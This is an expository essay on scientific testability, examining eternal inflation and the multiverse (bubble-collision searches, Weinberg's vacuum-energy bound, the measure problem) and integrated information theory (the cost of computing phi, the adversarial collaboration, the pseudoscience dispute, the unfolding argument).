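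Even an astronomer who waited forever could see only matter that is now within 62 billion light years. Seeing farther is logically possible but physically impossible under known laws. Only a revision of those laws, or something as exotic as a wormhole, could remove the limit.

### Why inflation may never end

Inflation is a proposed burst of extremely fast expansion in the early universe. Guth reviews the evidence for it in *Eternal inflation and its implications*. The cosmic microwave background, radiation left over from the hot early universe, is equally intense in all directions to one part in 100,000. Without inflation, signals would have had to travel at 100 times the speed of light to even out the temperature in time.

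In one type of model, an unstable high-energy state called the false vacuum drives the expansion. It decays at random, as radioactive atoms do, and where it decays, inflation stops and a "bubble" universe like ours begins. But the false vacuum that remains keeps expanding. If it expands at a rate H and decays at a rate Γ, its volume is proportional to

e^((3H − Γ)t)

which grows for ever if 3H is larger than Γ. Guth says that this is so in any successful model. To illustrate, imagine a strip of false vacuum that triples in length while a third of it decays. Two pieces as long as the original remain, then four, then eight.

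In another type of model, a field loses energy like a ball rolling downhill, while quantum fluctuations push it slightly up or down. While one region grows into about 20 regions of its original size, the field has to move uphill in only one of them, on average, for inflation to continue forever.

The wall of a bubble moves outwards at nearly the speed of light, but the false vacuum around it has an event horizon too. If the false vacuum expands at a rate H of 10³⁷ per second, bubbles that form more than 2c/H (about 6 × 10⁻²⁹ metres) apart will never meet. If string theory is also right, each bubble can settle into a different one of the landscape's possibilities, with its own particles and forces.

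Guth considers eternal inflation unavoidable in models with a false vacuum and very likely in the others. Two recent works dispute the usual argument for it. *Breaking Eternal Inflation* (2025) objects that the argument treats quantum uncertainty as a real random fluctuation although nothing has measured the field, which is the measurement problem again. According to *Addressing the so called quantum/classical "divide" in gravitational contexts* (2025), there is currently "no solid argument" for eternal inflation, and in theories where collapse really happens, whether inflation is eternal depends on the details of the collapse. So it is uncertain whether inflation implies other universes.

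### Searching for collisions

A bubble that formed close enough to ours would have collided with it. The collision could have left a round patch in the microwave background, slightly warmer or cooler than its surroundings and perhaps with a sharp edge. At an angle θ from the centre of the patch, the temperature would differ from the average by

ΔT/T = p + q × cos θ

inside the edge and by nothing outside it, where p and q depend on the collision.

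In *First Observational Tests of Eternal Inflation*, Feeney, Johnson and colleagues (2010) searched seven years of data from the WMAP satellite for signs that our universe had collided with another. A computer program picked out 15 unusual patches, and the researchers discarded four that overlapped the glare of our galaxy. They compared how well the standard model of cosmology explained each remaining patch with and without a collision. In every case the data favoured the explanation without one, by at least 45 to 1. Four patches resembled a collision more than the false alarms in a simulated sky did, but not enough to count as evidence. An improved search, *Hierarchical Bayesian Detection Algorithm for Early-Universe Relics in the Cosmic Microwave Background* (Feeney, Johnson and McEwen, 2012), ruled out, with 95% confidence, theories that predict four or more detectable collisions over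 the whole sky.

More precise maps of the radiation's temperature will not help, because the patches would be large, there is only one sky, and chance variations at that scale already limit the search. Feeney, Elsner and colleagues (2015) calculated in *Forecasting constraints from the cosmic microwave background on eternal inflation* that measuring the radiation's polarization as well would improve the chance of detection by about 30%. They expected data from the Planck satellite and its near contemporaries to have "the final word".

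There may be a way around this limit. Free electrons in distant parts of the universe scatter the microwave background, and the polarization of the scattered light depends on how the sky looks from the electron's position. Astronomers could use this light to learn how the sky looks from many positions instead of one. Cai, Zhang and Guan estimate in *Eternal inflation bubble collision signature on CMB remote dipole and quadrupole fields* (2025) that combining a future microwave experiment with a large galaxy survey could tighten the limits about tenfold. They describe collisions as still unconfirmed.

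A confirmed collision would be strong evidence for eternal inflation, but failing to find one would rule out little. The expected number of collisions depends on how often bubbles form, which no existing model determines. A longer period of inflation inside our bubble would also have stretched any trace until it was too faint to see. Supporters can choose the formation rate and the length of inflation to accommodate a failed search, much as supporters of grand unification can choose a longer lifetime for the proton.

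### Weinberg's limit

The other main test concerns the cosmological constant, also called vacuum energy, the energy of empty space. Physicists would expect its density to be near the Planck density, the natural unit in a theory that combines gravity with quantum mechanics. The actual value is about 10¹²⁰ times smaller, and nobody has derived it from a theory.

In 1987 Weinberg asked how large the vacuum energy could be without preventing galaxies from forming. Expansion dilutes matter but not vacuum energy, so vacuum energy eventually dominates and pushes matter apart. Galaxies can form only before that happens. Astronomers then knew of objects whose light had been stretched by a factor of 5.5, so these had formed when matter was at least 5.5³, or about 170, times denser than it is today. The equations for a collapsing cloud add a factor of about three:

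largest vacuum energy ≈ 3 × 170 ≈ 500 times today's density of matter

In 1998 two teams found that distant supernovae were fainter than expected, which showed that the universe's expansion is accelerating. The vacuum energy density needed to explain this is about 2.3 times the density of matter, or roughly 1/200 of the limit. *A gentle introduction to the cosmological multiverse* (Janssen, 2026) gives the limit as about 10⁻¹¹⁸ of the Planck density and the measured value as about 10⁻¹²⁰.

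The limit alone is not evidence for other universes, because any universe with galaxies must satisfy it. The multiverse adds a reason to expect a value not far below the limit. If vacuum energy varies from bubble to bubble and all small values are equally common, most bubbles that contain galaxies will have values within a few powers of ten of the maximum. Weinberg took a risk with this reasoning in 1987, when many physicists expected the vacuum energy to be exactly zero. He wrote that if observations excluded values within a factor of ten to a hundred of the limit, this kind of reasoning would not explain why the vacuum energy is so small.

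If every value of the vacuum energy up to the limit were equally likely, the chance of one as small as we measure would be about 1 in 200. But bubbles with less vacuum energy contain more galaxies and so probably more observers. Allowing for this, Hugo Martel, Paul Shapiro and Weinberg calculated in 1998 that between 5% and 12% of observers should find a value as small as ours.

Carroll (2018), in *Beyond Falsifiability*, describes the discovery as an ordinary case of updating probabilities. Suppose that before 1998 a physicist considered three explanations, with the numbers below invented for illustration:

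| Explanation | Probability before | Chance of a value like the measured one | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unknown law makes the vacuum energy zero | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| An unknown law makes it small but not zero | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.5 |
| It varies across a multiverse | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

The multiverse has become five times more probable, but mostly because the most popular alternative failed. It has also become more probable that an unknown law makes the vacuum energy small.

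*Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* objects that such probabilities apply only if a multiverse exists, so they can show that the idea is consistent and plausible but cannot prove it. The probabilities indeed prove nothing, but scientists test any theory that predicts probabilities by calculating what we should expect to see if it were true. The weak point is the 0.1 in the third column, because nobody knows how to calculate it properly.

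### Infinity divided by infinity

Eternal inflation produces infinitely many bubbles, and every possible property occurs in infinitely many of them. The fraction of bubbles with a given property is therefore infinity divided by infinity, which has no definite value. Cosmologists call this the measure problem.

Guth illustrates it with whole numbers. If we count them as 1, 2, 3, 4 and so on, half of them are odd. But we can also list them as

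1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, 9, 11, 6, …

This list contains every whole number exactly once, yet two thirds of the numbers are odd however far we go. We have to choose an order to get a definite answer.

Relativity allows different observers to disagree about which of two bubbles formed first, because no signal can pass from the birth of one to the birth of the other. There is therefore no single order of formation in which to count them. Some ways of counting also give absurd results. Under one, the number of bubbles grows by a factor of e^(10³⁷) every second, so nearly all universes at any time are extremely young. We should then be almost certain that no civilization in the visible universe is even one second more advanced than ours. Under another, according to Janssen, random fluctuations in the cold, empty far future produce so many short-lived brains with false memories that we should expect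 to be one of them.

Cosmologists reject ways of counting that lead to such results, but more than one way remains. *How unitary cosmology generalizes thermodynamics and solves the inflationary entropy problem* (2011) concludes that until they solve this problem, inflation strictly makes no testable predictions and fails Popper's criterion. *A Small Patch Hypothesis in Cosmology* (2026) also says that eternal inflation weakens the theory's predictive power. However, *Eternal inflation near inflection points* (2025) reports that most approaches lead to similar conclusions and that the problem is less severe if all bubbles end up with the same physics. That exception does not help Weinberg's argument, which needs the physics to vary.

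Carroll replies that quantum mechanics also needs a rule for assigning probabilities, and that cosmologists already assume a reasonable one whenever they compare inflation with data. But physicists can check the quantum rule by repeating an experiment, whereas nobody can check a multiverse rule by sampling other universes. Carroll accepts that it is hard to see how we could ever know the right rule for the multiverse. If supporters choose a rule because it gives the measured vacuum energy, its agreement with that measurement doesn't test the multiverse theory.

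### Ellis and Silk against Carroll

In *Defend the integrity of physics*, Ellis and Silk (2014) accused some physicists of wanting to exempt elegant theories from experimental testing. They proposed asking a theory's supporters what observation would persuade them to abandon it, and considered the theory unscientific if there is none. In their view the multiverse fails this test, because every possible value of the vacuum energy would occur in some universe, so supporters could explain any measurement. They also feared that lowering the standard would damage public trust in science while politicians were questioning climate science and evolution, and would help pseudoscientists claim the same exemption.

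Their argument works against the bare idea that everything happens somewhere. It is weaker against Weinberg's version, because a vacuum energy a million times below the limit would have counted against that version. But the measure problem makes the argument somewhat stronger again, because supporters could try to accommodate a surprising value by changing how they count.

Carroll denies wanting to exempt anything. In a blog post, also called *Beyond Falsifiability*, he writes that falsifiability was never how scientists judged theories, and that they should describe their practice more honestly. He asks instead that a theory say something definite and that scientists judge it by how well it accounts for what they observe. Peter Woit, a critic of string theory, replied under the post that the simple argument from falsifiability was a straw man and that Carroll had ignored the critics' actual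 arguments.

Carroll's best argument is that physicists cannot avoid the question. Looking for a formula that gives the value of the vacuum energy makes sense if that value is the same everywhere, but is a waste of time if it varies from place to place, because then no such formula exists. A physicist who decides how to spend the next ten years is therefore betting on what lies beyond the horizon. Nobody can check the assumption that space continues unchanged out there, either. This shows that the multiverse matters to physics, but not that physicists have much evidence for it. Carroll concedes that in a century its probability might still lie anywhere between 0.2 and 0.8.

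Both sides appeal to Popper or reject him. Chakrabarty (2023) argues in *Is Falsifiability a ‘Blunt Instrument’ for Modern Physics?* that both misread him, because his criterion concerns only the logic of a theory. By that standard, some claims about other universes are falsifiable and others are not. "Somewhere there is a region with different laws" has the same form as "somewhere there is a raven that is not black", so no observation could refute it. But a model that gives a specific rate of bubble formation contradicts some conceivable observations, even if nobody could ever make them.

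Some physicists would rather do without such criteria. In *Criteria of Science, Cosmology, and Lessons of History*, Kragh (2012) quotes Leonard Susskind, a leading supporter of the landscape, who complained of the "Popperazi". Susskind thought it foolish to discard a right answer because it breaks a rule about what science is. Kragh answers that nobody can recognise a right answer without some standard of scientific validity.

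Ellis and Silk also pointed to a rival explanation, unimodular gravity, a modified form of general relativity in which the vacuum energy need not be huge. *Why trust a theory?* (2016) replies that unimodular gravity does not explain the vacuum energy's actual value and so predicts less than the multiverse does. *Multiverse Predictions for Habitability* (2025) reports that most cosmologists consider the multiverse unscientific because it makes no testable predictions, and tries to supply some. If we live in a typical inhabited universe, ours should be fairly good at providing whatever life needs. Biologists and astronomers may one day learn what life needs, and their findings could count against the multiverse, though the calculation again depends on how one counts universes.

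The two sides still largely disagree. *The BSM Rollercoaster, 1980-2000* (2026), a retrospective on particle physics, calls the case for exploring such explanations compelling but says that many physicists, even string theorists, view the multiverse "with suspicion or worse". Supporters often point out that no law fixes the Earth's distance from the Sun; there are many planets, and we live on one where life is possible. The retrospective acknowledges that the comparison with planetary systems is imperfect, because astronomers eventually observed other systems directly.

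### Can support cross a horizon?

Supporters also have an argument that does not depend on Weinberg's prediction. *Testing the Everett Interpretation of Quantum Mechanics with Cosmology* (2014) describes the multiverse as a consequence of falsifiable theories rather than a theory itself. If inflation passes its tests, perhaps we should believe its other implications too. Kragh asks more generally whether a theory's success on some predictions means that a further prediction has also passed a test.

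It has not, but it may still deserve belief. If a theory T implies a consequence C, then C is true whenever T is, so

P(C) ≥ P(T)

Anyone who gives T a probability of 0.9 must give C at least 0.9, whether or not anyone can check it.

Suppose a spaceship leaves our galaxy and travels until the expansion of space carries it past our event horizon. Nothing that happens on board after that can affect us. We still have good reason to think the ship exists, because under well-tested laws matter does not just vanish. To deny that it exists, we would need an extra law under which things cease to exist when they cross our horizon. That law would be very strange, because the horizon depends on the observer. Astronomers in a galaxy nearer the ship could still see it, so it would have to exist for them but not for us.

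The interior of a black hole is a harder case. General relativity predicts that a traveller who falls into a large one notices nothing special at the horizon and reaches the centre soon afterwards. For a black hole of mass M that does not spin, the time between the two is at most

πGM/c³

which is about a minute for a mass like that of the black hole at the centre of our galaxy. The traveller could test the prediction but could never report the result. Just inside the horizon of a large black hole, gravity is no more extreme than in places where the theory has already passed tests, so there is good reason to trust it. At the centre the theory predicts infinite density, and most physicists expect it to fail before that point. The same successful theory therefore gives strong support to one claim about the interior and very little to another.

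The tests must have checked the part of the theory that implies the claim, and for eternal inflation they mostly have not. The microwave background shows the effects of a late stage of inflation, when fluctuations in density were about one part in 100,000. Guth calculates that in models with a rolling field, inflation is eternal only where the fluctuations are of order one, so the theory must also hold under conditions that nobody has tested. *Issues in the Philosophy of Cosmology* makes a similar objection to false-vacuum models, which explain the formation of bubbles by extending known quantum physics to a setting where nobody can check it.

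### Claims that anyone could attach

If untestable consequences can inherit support, people could add whatever they like to a theory, an objection that critics also raise against Everett's theory. For example, someone could add to general relativity the claim that every spaceship turns to lead once it crosses our horizon, and the enlarged theory would make all the same successful predictions. Carroll gives a similar example, in which general relativity is correct but gravity will become repulsive in 2100.

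Probability theory shows why the addition gains nothing. Suppose that tests raise the probability of general relativity from 0.5 to 0.9, and that X has a probability of 0.001 and no connection with it. Then

P(general relativity and X) rises from 0.0005 to 0.0009

P(X) stays at 0.001

The combination becomes more probable only because general relativity does.

Supporters of the multiverse reply that other universes follow from inflation, whereas the lead was merely added. *Does the Actuality of Life Favor Many Actual Histories?* (2026) defends Everett's theory in the same way, saying that its many worlds come from applying quantum mechanics to everything and are not an "ad hoc multiplier". But the reply needs care, because X also follows from the enlarged theory. The consequence has to follow from the assumptions that the successful predictions need. One way to check is to delete the claim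 and see what happens to the rest:

| Claim that we cannot check | What happens if we delete it |
|---|---|
| The spaceship still exists | Tested laws need an arbitrary exception |
| A traveller survives crossing the horizon of a large black hole | General relativity needs an exception where gravity is moderate |
| Density becomes infinite at the centre of a black hole | No tested prediction changes |
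| Inflation produces other universes | Tested predictions survive, but the start of inflation is harder to explain |
| Other universes have different laws | No tested prediction of inflation changes |
| The spaceship turns to lead | Nothing is lost |

The entry on other universes is the disputed one. A cosmologist can avoid them by supposing that inflation began only shortly before the stage we can test, but must then explain why it began at all. *Eternal inflation near inflection points* notes that eternal inflation offers an explanation, because even if inflation starts very rarely, the regions where it does start soon make up most of space. This explanation works only if regions are counted by volume. Other universes are therefore more than an arbitrary addition to inflation, but they have much less support than the spaceship. Further success in predicting the pattern of the microwave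 background would add little support, because it would test the same late stage again. A confirmed bubble collision would add much more, because it would be evidence about what happened before our bubble formed.

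## Integrated information theory: is a theory of consciousness unscientific if its central quantity cannot be computed?

The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi introduced integrated information theory (IIT) in 2004 to explain what consciousness is and which physical systems have it. The theory identifies consciousness with integrated information, roughly the information that a system holds as a whole but its separate parts do not, and expresses the amount as a number, Φ (phi). Brains, unlike other universes, can be studied with instruments, but calculating Φ exactly is infeasible for systems of more than about 20 parts, and for a brain the number is not even well defined. In 2023, 124 researchers called the theory pseudoscience. According to a 2019 objection, nothing that a person or a machine does could ever show whether the theory is true, regardless of computing power.

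### From experience to Φ

Most theories of consciousness start from the brain, but integrated information theory (IIT) starts from experience. *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (2022), which presents the current version, lists five features that every experience is supposed to have. An experience exists for the one who has it, is specific, is a single whole, has definite limits, and has a structure, as when someone sees a blue book to the left of a piano. Supporters turn each feature into a requirement for physical systems. Because an experience is a single whole, for example, the system behind it must affect itself in ways that do not reduce to the effects of its separate parts.

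Suppose that two units, A and B, can each be 0 or 1, and that at every step each copies the other's previous state. The pair has four possible states, so someone who learns the present state gains 2 bits of information about the next one. Suppose we then cut the connections between the units and feed each one random noise instead. Each unit's present state now gives no information about its own next state, so the cut has destroyed 2 bits. That is the pair's integrated information in a simple version of the measure. If each unit copied its own previous state instead, the cut would destroy nothing and the integrated information would be 0, even though the pair's present state would still give 2 bits of information about its next one.

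There are several ways to cut a larger system, and the one that counts is the one that does the least damage:

integrated information = smallest value, over all cuts, of (information in the whole − information in the parts)

*Improved Measures of Integrated Information* (2016) calls this the "cruelest cut." If we add a third unit, C, that copies itself, separating C from A and B destroys no information. The integrated information of all three is therefore 0, while A and B on their own still have 2 bits. Under the theory, when sets of units overlap, only the set with the highest value is conscious, so C does not belong to the same conscious system as A and B.

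The full theory uses a more elaborate measure. Barrett, Milinkovic and colleagues explain in *Integrated information theory* (2026) that researchers would first find the conscious system by a comparison of this kind and then map the relations among all its parts. The shape of the map is supposed to determine what the experience is like. Φ is the sum of the integrated information in the map and gives the amount of consciousness.

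Some of the cuts block signals in one direction only. In a feedforward network, signals never travel back from output to input, so a cut that blocks only that direction destroys nothing. Feedforward networks therefore have a Φ of 0, however complicated they are, and the theory implies that only networks with feedback can be conscious.

### Counting the cuts

To cut n units into two groups, put each unit on one side or the other. That gives 2ⁿ arrangements, but each division appears twice, and one of them leaves a side empty. The number of cuts is therefore

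2ⁿ⁻¹ − 1

The current version of the theory also considers divisions into three or more parts, and finding the conscious system requires repeating the calculation for every subset of units.

| Units | Subsets to compare | Cuts of the full set into two parts | Cuts of the full set into any number of parts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 7 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 31 | 15 | 51 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 511 | 115,974 |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | 524,287 | 5 × 10¹³ |
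| 302 (the neurons of a small worm) | 8 × 10⁹⁰ | 4 × 10⁹⁰ | more than 10⁴⁵⁷ |

For the 86 billion neurons of a human brain, even the number of cuts into two parts has about 26 billion digits.

Evaluating a single cut is also a lot of work. *Towards Quantum Integrated Information Theory* (2018) puts it at about 9ⁿ/2 steps for a closely related measure. With cuts into two parts alone, the total for the full set is

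(9ⁿ / 2) × 2ⁿ⁻¹ = 18ⁿ / 4

A computer that performed 10¹⁸ steps a second would need about five weeks for 20 units and 360 billion years for 30. Each extra unit multiplies the work by 18, so a computer a million times faster could handle only about five more units. *Computing Integrated Information* (2016) puts the practical limit at 15 to 20 units. Trying only some of the cuts saves time but gives only an upper bound, because a skipped cut might do less damage.

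Here the theory's own prediction is missing, whereas Reines and Cowan needed apparatus, including an intense source of neutrinos and a large tank. Chemists similarly cannot solve the equations of quantum mechanics exactly for a large molecule. But physicists can calculate and measure the properties of small systems such as the hydrogen atom, and they have good approximations for many larger ones.

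For IIT, by contrast, there is no system in which people can both calculate Φ and check for consciousness. Supporters can calculate Φ for four logic gates, but nobody can find out whether the gates are conscious. Nobody can calculate it for people, who can report what they experience. In 2014 the computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued that a simple grid of inactive logic gates would have an enormous Φ if it were large enough, which he took as a refutation of IIT. Barrett and colleagues reply that such a grid would have only a minimal experience, an unchanging empty space, whatever its Φ. Neither side can check its view, because the grid cannot report what it experiences, if anything.

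### Proxies for Φ

Nobody has calculated Φ for any real physical system. Barrett and colleagues, who find much to admire in IIT, argue that a faster method of calculation would not be enough, because Φ has no definite value for a brain. The calculation requires the probability of each possible next state, given only the present one. But if we describe a neuron only as firing or silent, what it does next also depends on how recently it last fired. To find Φ, researchers must compare every way of dividing the brain into units, dividing time into steps and describing the units' states. If even one of these descriptions leaves out relevant history, the procedure gives no answer. The procedure also starts by treating all states as equally likely, which makes no sense for a voltage without fixed limits.

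Instead of the theory's central quantity, researchers measure other things, the most successful of which is the perturbational complexity index. To calculate it, they apply a magnetic pulse to the brain and record how varied the electrical response is across the scalp. The response is varied and widespread in people who are awake, but simple and local in deep sleep and under anaesthesia. Doctors have used the index to assess brain-injured patients who cannot communicate.

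Barrett and colleagues call the index a proxy for Φ, not an approximation. An approximation has a known maximum error, as when engineers calculate a rocket's path with Newton's theory instead of Einstein's. National income is only a proxy for the standard of living, because no formula connects the two. Different proxies for Φ often move in opposite directions when researchers change the same simulated system. Other theories of consciousness can also explain the results with magnetic pulses.

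It is a more serious problem for IIT if Φ is undefined than if it takes too long to calculate. If Φ has no value for a brain, no observation of a brain can contradict the claim that Φ measures its consciousness. By Popper's criterion, that claim is in much the same position as atomism was before anyone had estimated the size of an atom, though a better definition of Φ could make it testable. Other parts of IIT do not depend on a value for Φ. For example, supporters explain why we experience space as extended by pointing out that groups of neighbouring neurons in a grid overlap in the same pattern as the regions of the visual field.

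### Two theories, 256 participants

In an adversarial collaboration, supporters of rival theories agree in advance on an experiment and on which results would count against each theory. Ferrante, Gorska-Klimowska and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial testing of global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness*, report the largest such test of IIT. The rival theory, global neuronal workspace theory, holds that we become conscious of something when the brain broadcasts information about it widely, and that the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, plays a central part in the broadcast. Supporters of IIT expect consciousness to depend mainly on the back of the cortex.

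The 256 participants looked at faces, objects, letters and invented letters for 0.5, 1 or 1.5 seconds each, and watched for particular targets. Researchers recorded 120 of them with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which tracks blood flow, and 102 with magnetoencephalography, which measures the brain's magnetic fields from outside the head. The other 34 were epilepsy patients with electrodes inside their skulls. Teams that favoured neither theory collected and analysed the data. The pictures were easy to see, so a faint experience could not explain a missing signal.

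| Question | IIT's prediction and the result | Workspace theory's prediction and the result |
|---|---|---|
| Where is the information about what a person sees? | At the back, and adding the front does not help: confirmed | At the front too: confirmed for the type of picture, mostly not for its orientation |
| How does the brain maintain it? | Activity at the back lasts as long as the picture: confirmed by the agreed criteria | Bursts at the front when the picture appears and disappears: only the first burst found |
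| Which areas synchronise? | Areas at the back, throughout the experience: not found | Front and back, briefly: not found with the registered measure, found with another |

The successes were partial. Only 25 of the 657 electrodes at the back showed activity that lasted as long as the picture. Information about which way a face was turned faded after half a second, although the participants could still see the face. The agreed criteria were lenient, because a prediction passed if it held for any one feature of the pictures.

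The failure on synchrony was the most direct challenge to IIT. The researchers expected sustained, rapid synchrony between the areas that first receive visual signals and the areas that respond to faces or objects, but they found only brief synchrony at lower frequencies. Only 12 electrodes were in the early visual areas, compared with 472 in the prefrontal cortex, so the experiment may have missed sustained synchrony. The absence of the second burst predicted by workspace theory is harder to explain away, because none of the 655 electrodes at the front of the brain showed the predicted pattern, though many responded when the same pictures appeared.

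### Did the experiment test the theory?

None of these predictions came from a calculated value of Φ. Ferrante and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical core of IIT is hard to test directly, and that they tested proposals about how the brain implements it. To derive the synchrony prediction from that core, supporters need at least two auxiliary assumptions: that integrated information is highest at the back of the cortex, and that rapid synchrony reveals the connections that matter. Supporters can drop either assumption and keep the core, and they have some reason to drop the second because in IIT inactive neurons can contribute to an experience.

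Every test of a theory relies on auxiliary assumptions, but nobody can calculate what IIT's core claims and the assumptions used to test them together imply. Fermi's theory of beta decay let physicists calculate how often a neutrino should react. Supporters of IIT have to judge from anatomy and simple models which part of the brain has the most integrated information, so it is unclear how much a failed prediction should count against the core claims.

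The confirmed predictions give IIT's core little support either, because other theories make them too. Recurrent processing theory, for example, also locates visual consciousness at the back of the cortex, in feedback between visual areas. The prediction about synchrony was more distinctive of IIT, and it failed.

*Beyond Cortical Signatures*, from October 2026, finds that the experiment revealed more about the limits of present measurements than about the theories. A further test may remove some of these limits. *Protocol for testing global neuronal workspace and integrated information theories of consciousness* (Gibbons, McBride and colleagues, 2026), co-authored by Tononi, plans experiments on monkeys and mice. Researchers can record from single neurons much more freely in animals than in humans, but animals cannot describe what they see.

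### The charge of pseudoscience

The consortium announced its first results in 2023, and the press coverage provoked an open letter, posted on 15 September. The letter had 124 signatories, according to Scientific American's *Prominent Consciousness Theory Is Slammed as Bogus Science*. They objected that the experiment had not tested the theory's fundamental claims, and wrote that IIT should be labeled "pseudoscience" until it is testable as a whole. They also feared that taking it seriously would affect clinical and ethical decisions. The New York Times (2025) reports that critics pointed out that if any system that integrates information is conscious, plants might be slightly conscious too.

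The signatories were right that the experiment left the core of IIT untested, but that does not make the theory pseudoscience. Popper's examples of pseudoscience were theories whose followers could explain any result. Supporters of IIT had registered predictions that could fail, and one did. The theory's implication about plants may be hard to believe, but an implausible claim can still be testable. Daily Nous' *The Study of Consciousness, Accusations of Pseudoscience, and Bad Publicity* (2023) reports that some critics of IIT also rejected the letter and feared such accusations would damage the whole field.

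In *No theory of consciousness is scientific*, Hoel responded with the broader claim that no theory of consciousness is currently testable, so strictly speaking none is scientific. Unlike Popper's criterion, this makes a theory's scientific status depend on the equipment available at the time.

In March 2025 the critics explained their objections at greater length in *Nature Neuroscience*. Tononi, Albantakis and colleagues replied in the same journal (*Consciousness or pseudo-consciousness?*) that IIT explains subjective experience in objective, testable terms. They wrote that the original letter had "much fervor and little fact", and blamed the attack on a crisis in the dominant view, which treats consciousness as a kind of computation. In a third article, Gomez-Marin and Seth (2025) examined the charge and looked for lessons for the field.

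The argument continued after this exchange. *Are grand theories of consciousness a load of cobblers?* (Highfield, 2026) reports that the neuroscientists Melvyn Goodale and Adrian Owen argued in *Neuron* in October 2026 that grand theories of consciousness, including IIT and workspace theory, have not proved useful. This criticism is about what the theories have achieved so far, so better results could answer it.

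### The unfolding argument

In *The Unfolding Argument*, Doerig, Schurger and colleagues (2019) raised an objection to every theory that identifies consciousness with a particular pattern of connections. The objection would apply even if Φ were easy to calculate.

Engineers can replace a network that has feedback with one that has none. Suppose that a network's state x at each step depends on its previous state and on the current input u:

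x₁ = F(x₀, u₀), x₂ = F(x₁, u₁), x₃ = F(x₂, u₂), …

A network with feedback uses the same units for every step. An engineer could build a feedforward version with a new layer of units for each step, connecting each layer only to the next. It would give the same outputs for the same inputs, but signals would never travel back, so its Φ would be 0. Reproducing 10 seconds of activity in 1,000 units that update 1,000 times a second would take 10,000 layers and 10 million units. Doerig and colleagues rely on a more general theorem that a large enough feedforward network can imitate any relation between inputs and outputs as closely as we like.

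A system's Φ can also be raised without changing its behaviour. An added device with a very high Φ transforms the signals by some function g, and a feedforward network after it applies the inverse, g⁻¹, so the outputs stay the same. With a similar trick, a machine could report that it sees a cat while, according to IIT, it experiences the smell of ham.

The argument has four premises:

1. Scientists study consciousness through physical measurements, which they ultimately base on people's reports.
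2. For every network with feedback there is a feedforward network with the same inputs and outputs, and vice versa.
3. No experiment can tell the two apart without measuring what happens inside them.
4. Such internal measurements cannot show by themselves which network is conscious, because the relation between brain activity and consciousness is the very thing in question.

Supporters of IIT have to deny that a feedforward copy of a conscious brain could be conscious, because their theory is false if it could. No experiment can check that denial.

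Suppose surgeons replace the part of a woman's brain that processes sound with a feedforward implant that sends exactly the same signals to the rest of her brain. She still says she enjoys the sound of rain, and she passes every hearing test. According to IIT, her experience of sound has changed or disappeared. The argument's proponents later added a version in which an ordinary computer simulates a brain, since IIT implies that conventional digital computers are not conscious.

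If the premises are true, the obstacle is logical. A better scanner would show the wiring in more detail, but it could not tell us whether the wiring matters for consciousness. A faster computer would give the exact Φ of both networks, but their reports would still be the same. The claim that the copy is unconscious would fail even the weakest requirement for a test, because no possible report could contradict it.

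### The theory's replies

Supporters reply that many good theories have some untestable implications, and that scientists should judge a theory by the testable ones. SelfAwarePatterns' *A response to the unfolding argument* (2020), a blogger's summary of a published defence of IIT, describes this as the defence's strongest point. But, as with claims about other universes, an untestable implication gains support only if the successful predictions depend on the same assumptions. The magnetic-pulse results require only that consciousness and integration occur together in human brains, so they do not support the claim that a feedforward copy would be unconscious.

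Other critics of the unfolding argument say that it would rule out too many theories. The philosopher Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a conversation by looking up every reply in a gigantic table. It behaves like a person but broadcasts nothing through a global workspace, so supporters of workspace theory would face the same choice as supporters of IIT. Doerig and colleagues think their argument spares workspace theory because a feedforward network can also broadcast information, but this doesn't address the lookup table. If the argument's premises rule out nearly every theory about what happens inside a conscious system, at least one premise is probably too strict.

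The fourth premise is the most likely candidate. Researchers can compare brain activity with the reports of people who can speak, then use that activity to judge whether patients who cannot speak are conscious, as doctors already do with the magnetic pulse. This inference is reasonable for another human brain but much weaker for a feedforward copy, which differs from every brain in the comparison in exactly the respect in dispute.

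Supporters also reply that each of us knows directly that experience exists and what it is like, so we should test the theory on ourselves and then extend it to other systems. Herzog, Schurger and Doerig (2022), in *First-person experience cannot rescue causal structure theories from the unfolding argument*, answer that IIT separates experience from everything we can measure, including what people say about their own experience. The woman with the implant could not tell anyone that the sound of rain had gone, because the implant keeps her speech the same. If reports can be completely wrong in this way, supporters lose a reason to trust the reports about experience on which they based the theory's five features.

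Barrett and colleagues distinguish a strong version of IIT, which identifies consciousness with integrated information everywhere, from a weak version, which looks for measures that correlate with consciousness in particular circumstances. The weak version is testable now, and the experiments with magnetic pulses support it, but they do not show that the strong version is true. Doerig and colleagues suggest that human brains have so much feedback because it saves energy and space in the skull. Integration would then accompany human consciousness without being identical to it. Deciding between these explanations would require establishing whether a system without feedback can be conscious, and on the premises of the unfolding argument, nothing could count as evidence either way.
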